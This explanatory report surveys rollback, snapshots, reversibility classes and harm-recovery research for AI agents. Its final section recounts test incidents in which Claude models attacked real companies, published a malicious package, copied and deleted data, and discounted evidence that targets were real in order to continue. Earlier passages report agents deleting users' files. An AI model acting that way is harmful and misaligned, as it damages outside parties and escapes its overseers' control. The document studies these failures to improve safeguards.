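In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. While he was at lunch, Claude deleted a year of notes on constitutional law and the syllabus for his current course. Claude reported the deletion before Baude noticed it, said that it had not restored anything, and asked whether he could recover the files through Dropbox or wanted it to try. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) gives the fullest account.

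Baude recovered all of them through Dropbox, which stores copies of a user's files on its own computers and keeps deleted files for 30, 180 or 365 days, depending on the customer's plan. The recovery was possible because the copies lay outside the folder that the agent was changing, Baude could restore them himself, and he knew about the deletion long before the copies expired. At PocketOS, a copy also survived, and Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. But he needed the host's help to restore the data, and for most of two days nobody could confirm that a copy existed.

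Honest reporting also helped. An agent that admits its mistake at once leaves almost all of a 30-day window for recovery. If Claude had said only that the page numbers were done, Baude might not have opened the old notes until he next taught the course.

An attempt to undo a mistake can destroy data. In August 2026, an agent trying to undo an error mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*.

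### Snapshots, transactions and sagas

Baude and PocketOS recovered data from general-purpose copies made for other reasons. Researchers are now building rollback into the agents' own software, mostly with three methods from database engineering.

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. The full state s = (m, w) consists of m, everything the snapshot records, and w, the rest of the world. If an agent's actions change the state to (m′, w′), restoring the snapshot produces (m, w′). This equals the original state only if nothing outside the recorded system has changed (w′ = w).

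A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The database keeps the changes provisional until the program either commits them, which makes them permanent, or aborts, which discards them. Banks use transactions to move money between two accounts so that one balance can't change without the other. An agent working inside a transaction can try something, look at the result and abort. But transactions work only in systems that can hold changes back, which an email server can't do when it delivers a message.

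A saga divides a task that no single transaction can cover into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, if a travel agent has booked a flight and then a hotel but cannot get a rental car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The cancellations may cost money, and other people can see the bookings in the meantime, so the saga ends in an acceptable state but does not restore the original one. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas for databases in 1987. SagaLLM, a system from 2025, applies the idea to groups of language-model agents that plan together.

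An agent's task may need all three methods at once. It might edit files, insert database records and call a web service, and each of these systems has its own way of keeping versions, or none. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that accompanies every command to every system. To abort the task, the software would look up everything recorded under that identifier, then restore a snapshot in systems that keep versions and run a compensating action in the others. The proposal leaves some difficult questions open, such as how to abort one agent's task without undoing another agent's writes to the same data.

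Other systems save checkpoints, which are regular snapshots of a long task. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) lists several of these systems, including GoEX, which manages checkpoints and undo inside one running program, and AgentRewind, which returns a long task to an earlier checkpoint. It notes that these systems keep the recovery record inside the program that wrote it. DeepSeek Harness, which runs everything in a single process, lost every session in which the experimenters caused a fault. PocketOS had the same weakness on a larger scale, because it stored its scheduled backups in the volume they were meant to protect.

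Checkpoints raise a further problem when they restore the agent's memory along with its files. An agent that sends a payment and is then restored to an earlier checkpoint has no record of the payment and may send it again. ACRFence, a 2026 system, keeps a separate record of irreversible effects and uses it to restrict what the agent may retry after a restoration.

The same confusion can arise without a checkpoint, when a command succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (2026) tests how agents handle faults of this kind by pairing a normal run of each task with a run in which something goes wrong. In the main test, the agents completed 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs, but they recovered in only 1,124 (46.7%) of the faulty versions of those 2,406 runs. Competence at a task was therefore a poor guide to whether the agent could recover from a fault in it. In a small scripted demonstration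 on two of the tasks, checking whether the first command had gone through prevented a needless repeat in all 40 simulated cases.

### STRATUS

The clearest example of a rollback rule for agents comes from cloud computing. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of language-model agents that repair faults in cloud services, a job that companies usually give to engineers on call. Repairs are risky because a wrong one can turn a small fault into a large outage. STRATUS works as follows:

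1. A detection agent notices that the service is failing.
2. A diagnosis agent looks for the cause. It can read the state of the system but not change it.
3. A mitigation agent proposes a repair and carries it out as a transaction, which is a short series of commands.
4. The system compares the severity of the problem before and after the repair.
5. If the repair has made matters worse, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent, and the mitigation agent can try something else.

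An ordinary program, not a language model, controls the order of these steps. Let μ(s) be the severity of the problem in state s. A transaction that takes the system from s to s′ may stand only if

μ(s′) ≤ μ(s).

Chen and colleagues call this property "transactional no-regression". Suppose a service starts with a severity of 3 and the first repair raises it to 5. STRATUS reverses the repair, returning the severity to 3. If a second repair lowers it to 1, STRATUS keeps it, and 1 becomes the limit for the next repair. By induction, the severity after any number of transactions is never higher than it was at the start.

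This rule is much easier to apply than N(s, a) ⊆ R because the monitor can run a command and measure the result instead of predicting it. But the proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that every command has an undo that faithfully restores the earlier state, and that each transaction contains a limited number of commands. Severity can still rise during a transaction, so the limit on commands restricts how long a bad repair may affect users.

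STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many simulated cloud faults as the best earlier agents on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, when tested with several models. So being able to undo a failed attempt seems to make an agent more useful as well as safer, because it can try again without the changes left by the last attempt.

The guarantee covers only damage that the severity measure detects. If a repair deleted the service's backups, users would notice nothing and no alarm would go off. Severity would stay the same, so STRATUS would let the repair stand. Deleting PocketOS's database would have raised severity sharply, but the agent that did it had no way to undo its command. A system like STRATUS has to prevent its agents from running commands they can't undo.

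### Classes of reversibility

Deciding which commands to keep away from an agent requires a way of sorting them. Two groups proposed one in 2026. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, studied what happens when a user changes their mind while an agent is working, and divided actions into four classes:

- Idempotent actions leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, such as setting and unsetting an option.
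- Compensable actions have no inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state, such as canceling a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one that costs too much, such as deleting the only copy of some data.

("Idempotent" normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file is idempotent in that sense, so the word is a confusing label for harmless actions.)

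Zhai and colleagues' main conclusion is that a better planner cannot make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it. The difficulty depends on the tools, and designers can reduce it by adding ways to cancel actions or by moving irreversible steps to the end of a task. The researchers also measure a task by the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible. This measure is crude because an agent with ten tools might call its only irreversible one at every step or never.

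When a user changes a request, Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the change and rolls back to just before it. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as arranging travel, the results were about as good as starting again, while the agent discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. Zhai and colleagues prove that returning to this point takes the least work of any single rollback point. But the method also reverses later steps that did not conflict with the change, so undoing only the conflicting step could sometimes take less work.

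Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, proposed five classes, with a suggested rule for each:

| Class | What recovery requires | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
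| R4, irreversible | Impossible | Never act on its own |

An action belongs to R1 only if it meets three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. The deletion of Baude's files met all three. The PocketOS deletion failed the second because only Railway could restore the data, which makes it R3 in hindsight. At the time, anyone who trusted Railway's documentation would have classified it as R4.

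The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended message to outsiders in R4, because nothing can make the recipients forget it. Waghmare and Sufi's classification is safer for a monitor, since a correction does little good if the first message contained a password or a customer's medical history.

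### What 536 tools can undo

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They labeled 333 tools as having no effect and the other 203 as restorable (31), compensable (18), hard to recover from (39) or irreversible (115). By this count, exact rollback would cover only about 15% of the tools that have an effect. The labels are drafts prepared with the help of AI. Each reflects the broadest effect a tool can have, so many uses of a tool will be easier to reverse than its label suggests.

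MCP already lets developers attach hints to a tool, for instance that it only reads data or that it can destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes for the 481 tools where they could make a comparison. The resulting class matched the draft label for 363 tools, was higher for 85, and was lower for 33. For 20 tools, a system that relied on the hints would have let an agent act without approval where the draft label required it. Ten of those tools had read-only hints but a draft label of irreversible.

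Nobody has established which side is right in the 118 differences, so they can't simply be counted as errors. Some are unavoidable because no combination of hints can express that an action is compensable. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. The review matched 75 of the labels, put 67 in a higher class and put 6 in a lower one. People who use the same scheme can evidently reach different answers, often because they assume different things about who might see the change or who would have to repair it.

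The recovery tests are stronger evidence than the labels. In one set, an agent edited a text file after the system had saved a copy, and the researchers then tested three methods of undoing the edit. The first restored the whole saved file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's edit.

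| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Recovers the original | Recovers the original | Recovers the original |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a human | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a human | Leaves the file for a human |

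All four versions of the test file gave the same results. If the system could not save a copy first, it treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it.

Restoring the whole file always brought back its exact earlier state, which is what a simple test of rollback would check, but in two of the three situations it destroyed somebody's work. The same thing happened in a database when an agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. The undo command deleted the table along with the row, leaving the database exactly as it had looked before the agent started.

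Most software developers use Git to keep versions of their code. Its usual command for undoing the latest saved change removed the agent's change when nothing else had happened. If a colleague had saved a change after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's change from the current version's history and left the agent's in place. If the agent had saved its change in the middle of merging two versions, the command restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress.

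Whether closing a browser tab could be undone depended on the browser and the type of text editor. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a simple text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. Together, these tests show that a tool's name is not enough to tell whether its effects are reversible, but they all used small, artificial examples, so they don't measure how often recovery fails in practice.

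Asking a human before every risky action can also mean frequent interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when their rules would have stopped it. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the model would have had to ask for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. In 29 other runs, an attacker had succeeded and the harmful action was identifiable. The rules would have paused that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that asked before every change would have paused it in 18. The rules caught the other 11 because they treat a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent that has read private data can include it in the address it requests.

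Before each command runs, POLAR, another 2026 system, searches for a way to undo it and rejects the command if the prospects for undoing it are too poor. This resembles black-box Simplex, which allows an action only when a recovery plan already exists.

### A file, a refund and an email

Suppose an agent works for an online shop that accepts returns within 30 days. At 9:00, the system takes a snapshot of the shop's files and order database. The agent then makes a mistake that spreads through three actions:

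- At 9:05, it edits an internal policy file and changes the limit from 30 days to 90.
- At 9:10, it refunds $80 to a customer whose order is 60 days old.
- At 9:15, it emails 2,000 customers to tell them about the new limit.

At 9:20, a colleague corrects a phone number elsewhere in the policy file. The manager discovers the mistake at 9:30 and restores the 9:00 snapshot.

| Action | What the snapshot restores | What remains | What could compensate |
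|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | The 30-day limit | The loss of the colleague's correction | Entering the phone number again |
| Refund | The order, marked as not refunded | $80 in the customer's account | Asking for the money back, or accepting the loss |
| Email | An outbox without the message | 2,000 customers who expect 90 days | Sending a correction, or honoring the offer |

In the notation above, m is the shop's files and database, and w includes the customer's bank account and what 2,000 people believe. Restoring the snapshot resets m but doesn't change w. It also makes the shop's records wrong, because they no longer show the refund or the email. If the agent starts again from the restored state, it may see no refund on the order and pay another $80.

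Instead of restoring the whole snapshot, the manager would do better to use a three-way merge, which can correct the file and keep the new phone number. The order database should keep the record of the refund and add a new entry for whatever happens next, as a saga would. The file edit is restorable, but getting the $80 back requires the customer's agreement, which puts the refund in R3. Zhai and colleagues would classify the email as compensable, while Waghmare and Sufi would classify it as irreversible. The cost of correcting it depends on how many people have already relied on the offer, which the manager can't determine from the shop's systems.

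A delay would have helped more than a better snapshot. If the system had held the refund and the email for half an hour, the manager could still have canceled both at 9:30. Railway's 48-hour window similarly delays an irreversible action long enough that somebody may notice the mistake.

### Where rollback stops

Rollback helps most with the third of the four requirements, that the takeover come early enough. The owner of a deleted file can still restore it as long as a backup copy exists, whereas a driver must brake before the crash. Rollback also reduces the need for a dynamics model, because nobody has to predict how an agent might damage a file that can be restored. However, someone still has to know which other systems the agent's commands could affect.

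Rollback helps less with defining failure and safety. A snapshot provides one definite state to return to, and saving it is easier than listing every safe state. But somebody still has to recognize a mistake, and a snapshot saved after an unnoticed mistake will preserve it.

Rollback does not secure the backup's authority. The token that the PocketOS agent found could delete the data and the customer's backups with one command, so the task policy had power over its own backup policy. The copies need separate storage and permissions, and the agent must not be able to shorten their retention period.

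Even with these measures, rollback works only on systems that the operator can record and rewrite. Once somebody builds on a change in those systems, fully restoring the earlier state also destroys their work. Rollback cannot take back a message that an outsider has read, recover money that a customer has spent or reverse a change in another organization's computers. A person or the agent itself has to plan a specific repair for each of these effects.

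## Repairing harm after an agent has caused it

When no saved copy can restore what an agent has damaged, someone has to devise a repair. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long tasks, points out that such a compensating action can also fail. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how an agent that operates a desktop computer could plan its own repairs, and what people want from those repairs.

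### Starting from a harmful state

Suppose an agent downloads a routine software update from the vendor's official server. Attackers have taken over the server, and the update adds the computer to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines used to flood websites with traffic. Every step looked safe when the agent took it. The agent could disconnect the computer and stop the malicious program in seconds. It could remove the update and scan for viruses, or restore the whole system from a trusted backup. It could also wipe the disk, reinstall everything, change all the passwords and check the other computers on the network.

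Li and colleagues call the problem of choosing and carrying out such a repair harm recovery. The agent starts in a harmful state and follows a path τ of actions and states that ends in a state s_T. The best recovery policy maximizes

E[A(τ)], subject to s_T ∈ S_safe,

where A(τ) scores how well the path matches what people want from a repair. S_safe contains the states in which the agent has mitigated the original harm "to the extent possible".

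ReGuard takes over before failure, but this agent starts inside the failure set U, so the inductive proof for backup controllers does not apply. The words "to the extent possible" also make the safe set depend on what the agent can do. If the agent has destroyed the only copy of a file, nobody can repair the harm, so the state without the file can count as safe.

Li and colleagues assume that an external classifier has already labeled each state harmful or safe, which lets them study repair separately from detection. In practice, detection may be harder than repair. STRATUS could measure whether a cloud service was failing, but no comparable measurement shows that an email has gone to the wrong person.

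### Disagreement over what counts as a good recovery

Li and colleagues had a language model write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with several recovery plans for each, to find out what people value in a repair. Twenty people with programming skills first explained their choices between pairs of plans. The researchers derived eight qualities from these explanations: comprehensiveness, focus, likelihood of success, speed, long-term resolution, avoidance of side harms, communication, and respect for the user's autonomy. Another 230 people then rated plans on these qualities and chose the one they would want the agent to carry out, producing 1,130 comparisons.

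The raters favored fast, narrowly targeted plans. With the other ratings held equal, an extra point on the five-point scale raised a plan's odds of being chosen by about 29% for speed and 28% for focus, but lowered them by 27% for comprehensiveness. Likelihood of success had no detectable effect. This is a problem for training a backup policy on these choices, because a fast plan that fails does not repair the harm. However, the ratings probably overlap, so the effect of any single quality is hard to isolate. Priorities also varied by setting, with communication and autonomy mattering more in mental health support and speed mattering more in traffic routing.

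Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.15. It is defined as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. If each rater picked the first plan half the time, p_e would be 0.5, and a kappa of 0.15 would mean that they agreed on 57.5% of the pairs.

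Li and colleagues attribute the raters' disagreement to real differences in values. Their method probably added to it, because they told the language model to write situations with "no single clear best way" to fix the harm. People might agree more about everyday accidents. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, because raters had to absorb a long technical description before choosing.

The raters compared plans and did not judge whether the final states were safe, so their disagreement concerns the score A(τ) more directly than S_safe. But "to the extent possible" has no definite meaning until someone decides how much more effort the remaining harm justifies. One owner of the botnet computer might be satisfied once the malicious program stops, while another would not trust the machine until someone had wiped the disk. These two owners need different safe sets, whereas a car with its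 brakes on is at rest regardless of who owns it.

Li and colleagues aim for broad consensus and leave it to future work to tailor recovery to each user's risk tolerance. A designer could also set a minimum response that almost everyone accepts, such as stopping the malicious program, and ask the owner about the rest. The owner would have to be available or have answered beforehand.

### How BackBench ranks repairs

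Li and colleagues built BackBench, a benchmark that tests agents on a simulated Ubuntu Linux desktop. Its 50 tasks come from 25 harmful situations, each used once with a limit of 15 steps and once with a limit of 50. The situations cover five kinds of harm: lost access to systems, financial loss, damaged data, deliberate misuse and security breaches. The agent receives a description of the harm, so it does not have to detect the harm itself.

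The researchers compared three systems, all of which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to operate the computer. The base model started work without a separately chosen plan. In the other two systems, Claude first wrote ten candidate plans:

- The rubric system had GPT-4.1 compare every pair of plans using the eight qualities, and it selected the plan with the most wins.
- The reward-model system used a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, trained on the 1,130 human comparisons. It scored each plan and selected the highest.

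The agent then carried out the selected plan but could depart from it if something unexpected happened. Thirty people watched pairs of videos of the results and chose the better recovery in each pair. Li and colleagues used these choices to calculate ratings like those of chess players. The rubric system scored 75 points above the base model, and the reward-model system 120 points above it.

A lead of D points means that people should prefer the higher-rated system with probability

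1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

This gives a win rate of 61% for a 75-point lead and 67% for a 120-point lead, but neither number measures how much harm was undone. A system that repaired 10% of the damage could beat one that repaired 5% every time. Li and colleagues told the raters to use speed as the tiebreaker when two agents achieved the same outcome, so a system that repaired 95% could lose to one that did the same work faster. One rater preferred an agent that sent a correction 13 seconds into the video to one that took 19 seconds, while noting that neither correction told the recipients what to do.

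The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of human preferences. Both improved systems had a written plan and the base model did not, so some of the gain may come from simply having a plan. Testing a system that picked one of the ten plans at random would have separated the two effects. It is also unclear which selection method is better, because an automated judge ranked the rubric system above the reward model.

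Under that judge's instructions, an agent that cannot reverse the harm can still earn a high mark by documenting the damage, telling the user and preventing a repeat. One of the instructions' examples of a highly effective outcome is an agent that finds files encrypted by ransomware, records the extent of the damage, saves the logs and sets up checks on future backups, even though the files remain encrypted.

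### Getting back to an earlier state

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested a kind of repair with a definite right answer: putting a computer back as it was before a mistake. They used ordinary tasks on simulated Linux and Windows desktops, such as editing slides, so the mistakes were slips and not serious harms. Each test case worked as follows:

1. An agent completes a task. The researchers replay its actions three times and keep the case only if the task succeeds every time.
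2. They replay the actions again and stop partway. The state at that point becomes the target.
3. The same model, now under instructions to go off track, takes a wrong action (up to five in the harder version). The researchers keep the case only if the resulting state fails the task.
4. The agent gets a limited number of steps to recover.
5. The researchers replay the remaining actions of the original successful run.

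The agent has restored the state only if the replay completes the task and the screen after recovery matches the target almost exactly. Both checks are needed because a screenshot alone could miss a changed settings file, and the replay alone could succeed by luck with the wrong window open.

In the first set of tests, the agents received no instruction to go back and continued from the mistake. In a later set, Bang and colleagues tested whether a recovery policy helped agents finish whole tasks. A separate model monitored the agent for errors and chose a state to return to, and the agent's own model then tried to restore that state.

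| Model | Restored unprompted, up to 2 steps | Restored unprompted, up to 10 steps | Tasks completed without recovery policy | Tasks completed with recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% | 54.9% | 51.6% |

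The unprompted rates are low, but they understate how often agents correct their mistakes. An agent that corrects an error and then continues with the task moves past the target, so it fails the test. This probably explains why the three agents that were best at restoring did worse when they had more steps.

A looser criterion gives a much higher recovery rate. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using desktop programs and websites, and found that the agents overcame 725 (52%) without help. Duan and colleagues counted any valid way around the problem as a recovery, whether or not the agent restored the earlier state. That standard is reasonable for filling in a form, but less reassuring when the mistake changed something outside the task, such as a file that the agent overwrote on the way to a correct result.

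When Bang and colleagues explicitly told agents to return to the target and showed them what it looked like, the restoration rate rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points. The agents evidently had some ability to recover that they didn't use while pursuing a task. This supports giving recovery to a separate backup policy with its own instructions, even if the same model runs both the task and the backup. EvoCUA-32B was an exception on Linux, where it restored at most 4.4% of the states after a single wrong action, across four settings. Bang and colleagues suspect that extensive training on runs that head straight for the goal weakened its ability to go back.

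The recovery policy had small effects on whole tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 1.5 percentage points and Qwen3.5-9B gained 2.8, but each result averages only two runs, and Qwen's results with recovery varied by more than its gain. The two specialist models, UI-TARS and EvoCUA, completed fewer tasks with the policy than without it.

Imperfect repairs seem to have misled the agents that resumed work afterward. In one case, an agent was changing a document's font when the recovery policy left a terminal window covering the font menu. The agent scrolled as if the menu were still open. A backup policy therefore needs to check that its repair worked before it hands back control, rather than rely on an agent's belief that it did.

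People agreed more often about restoration than about the quality of recovery plans. When asked whether a state matched its target, pairs of raters gave the same answer in 82% of cases (kappa 0.45). The cases were unusually difficult because Bang and colleagues chose ones on which two automated tests disagreed. Whether a state has been restored is easier to settle than whether a repair is good, but the first question is useful only when restoration is possible.

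### A confidential spreadsheet in a public channel

In one BackBench task, an agent has shared a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's public chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. In Li and colleagues' example, the recovering agent deletes the message and checks in both the chat and spreadsheet programs that only the accounting team has access. It then shares the file in the correct channel and explains the mistake to the people concerned.

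Deleting the message stops more people from finding the spreadsheet through the channel. Restricting access to the spreadsheet also stops anyone who has copied the link but not opened it. Sharing the spreadsheet again completes the original task. But none of these actions affects people who have already read the spreadsheet, and they may have downloaded it or taken a screenshot.

Suppose five new people open the file every minute. If the agent cuts off access after two minutes, ten people have seen the contents. If it takes 20 minutes, 100 people have, and no later action can lower that number. Speed matters more than a thorough investigation in this case, so the raters' general preference for fast, focused plans makes sense here.

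After access to the spreadsheet is closed, the best course is less clear. The agent could look up who opened the file and ask them to delete any copies, but it would have to trust their answers. A public apology might prompt colleagues to look for the file, while silence would leave the affected employees unaware that others had seen their information. The accounting manager may consider the incident over once the permissions are correct, but an employee whose details are in the spreadsheet may disagree, and the phrase "to the extent possible" does not determine who is right.

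Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) found the same boundary in AIR, a system that responds to incidents as an agent works. After each action, AIR checks for incidents described in plain-language rules. If one has occurred, the agent follows the rule's instructions for containing and repairing it, then abandons the original task. In tests with an agent that ran code, AIR repaired all 14 incidents in which the agent had copied sensitive files to an unprotected folder, since it could delete the copies. AIR also detected all 25 incidents in which the agent had posted sensitive files online, but Xiao and colleagues classified these as irreversible and did not score repair.

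This test scored repairs for only seven of its 25 types of incident, and AIR repaired all 122 incidents of those types. The other 18 types include faulty program code, which a programmer could presumably rewrite, so not all of them are irreversible in the ordinary sense. The perfect score also depended on rules that people had written for the test's known risks. When a language model wrote the rules, some required impossible repairs such as "restore deleted file".

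### Does repair weaken prevention?

Li and colleagues present repair as a second layer of protection when prevention fails. They acknowledge that repair could, "if misapplied", reduce the incentive to invest in prevention. In AIR, repair can also support prevention, because the agent writes a new rule after each incident to block similar plans. Xiao and colleagues judged the new rule effective in all 25 cases of files posted online, even though nobody could repair the harm in those cases.

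The incentive problem remains, however, and a simple calculation shows why. Let L be the loss from an accident and r the share of it that repair removes. A safeguard that lowers the probability of an accident by Δp saves

Δp × (1 − r) × L.

A safeguard saves an operator less money when repair can undo more of the harm. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each month of an accident that costs its operator $10,000, and a filter that costs $50 a month would halve that chance. Without repair, the filter saves $100 a month on average, so it is worth buying. If repair removes 80% of the loss, the filter saves only $20 a month, so the operator drops it.

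Dropping the filter can be reasonable, since it cuts the operator's expected monthly cost, including the price of the filter, from $150 to $40. But if the operator then gives the agent five times as much unsupervised work, and the risk grows in proportion, the expected cost rises to $200 a month. The calculation also leaves out harm to others. If the filter had also been blocking leaks of employee data, removing it would harm the employees, and repair could not restore their privacy.

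*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) cites a distinction that the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker suggested in 1972 between reducing the size of a loss, as repair does, and reducing its probability, as prevention does. A safety net need not discourage prevention. *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via a BSDE approach* (2025) summarizes earlier results in which buying insurance and reducing the probability of a loss can go together. This can happen when an insurer charges careful customers less. An operator with a good repair tool gets no similar reward for having fewer accidents unless a regulator, insurer or customer offers one.

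Software companies already promote recovery as a reason to supervise agents less, although they offer snapshots rather than planned repairs. Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* tells users that checkpoints let them "pursue more ambitious and wide-scale tasks". Salesforce's *Checkpoints* advises customers to use automatic approval "more confidently, knowing you can always roll back".

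There is less evidence about how users respond. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in Anthropic's study of its own users, new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grew with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to watch for problems instead of approving actions in advance, which works for mistakes they can still undo but comes too late for a leak. The study doesn't show whether recovery tools caused the change, since users may have learned to trust the agent.

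Relaxing supervision is easiest to defend for actions that the recovery tool can undo. Claude Code's checkpoints can undo the agent's file edits but not the effects of commands it runs in the terminal. A user who stops reviewing those commands because checkpoints exist loses the chance to block a harmful one and still cannot use a checkpoint to reverse its effects.

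## Agents that acted on outside systems during tests in 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the computers of real companies and sent false information to a police website. A backup policy should be easy to use during a test, because disconnecting the agent from the internet stops it at once and usually does no harm beyond leaving the test unfinished. In the most serious incidents that Anthropic reported, nobody disconnected the agents, because nobody knew the agents had reached real systems.

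### Four tests with an open connection

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in exercises built by one outside partner. In each exercise, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its released models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

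- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target in four separate runs. It copied user data and deleted records.
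- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, then concluded that they were real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal these actions and no sign that the models coordinated with other agents or pursued goals beyond the exercise. It still judged their behavior misaligned, because they acted recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing.

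The Opus 4.6 incident is the clearest example of a missing backup. Baheri and Wei's proof relies on a HALT command, but in this exercise the agent tried to stop and could not.

### A judgment about the wrong system

In these tests, the state s includes whether the computers that the agent can reach are real. Let N_sim(s, a) be the possible outcomes of an action in a simulation and N_real(s, a) its possible outcomes on the internet. Publishing a malicious package inside a simulation harms nobody, and resetting the simulation removes it, so

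N_sim(s, a) ⊆ R.

On the internet, strangers may install the package before anyone withdraws it, so N_real(s, a) includes states from which nobody can recover. A monitor that assumes the agent is in a simulation will approve the action. Its reasoning may be correct for a simulation, but the agent is connected to a real system. The monitor in the wet-road example made the same kind of mistake.

If the monitor cannot tell which environment it is in, it has to allow for both:

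N(s, a) = N_sim(s, a) ∪ N_real(s, a).

It must then block the action, however unlikely a connection to the real internet seems. Mythos 5 did not reason this way. Researchers later replayed part of its run and asked for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to at most 1 or 2%. In similar exchanges, the model retreated from its admission of possible harm in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

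This strict rule would also block the action in a properly isolated test if the monitor could not confirm the isolation, and Anthropic could then not measure dangerous abilities at all. Someone therefore has to check from outside the exercise whether the test is connected to the internet, which does not require guessing what the model believes. When Anthropic later searched its records for more incidents, it began by looking for signs of internet access, such as public addresses. A monitor could have looked for the same signs during the runs.

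### How the models treated the evidence

Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, that the incidents known at the time were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the prompts had misled the models, which then "arguably reasonably" mistook real systems for simulated ones. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

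The evidence against the first explanation is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers gave separate copies of the model each result from its run, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified only about 1% of them as real. At one point it noted that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, but it then decided that the internet it was using was probably simulated.

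Researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, much as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

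These replays can't reproduce the original conditions exactly, and language models graded many of the results. Even so, the replays suggest that correcting the false belief would have prevented some of the harm, but only if the correction left no room for doubt.

The other models made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company it was attacking was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in replays with clues that the attack was unauthorized. The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and at first concluded that it was on a complete replica. It stopped after realizing its mistake, but it continued the attack in most replays, so its restraint may have been luck.

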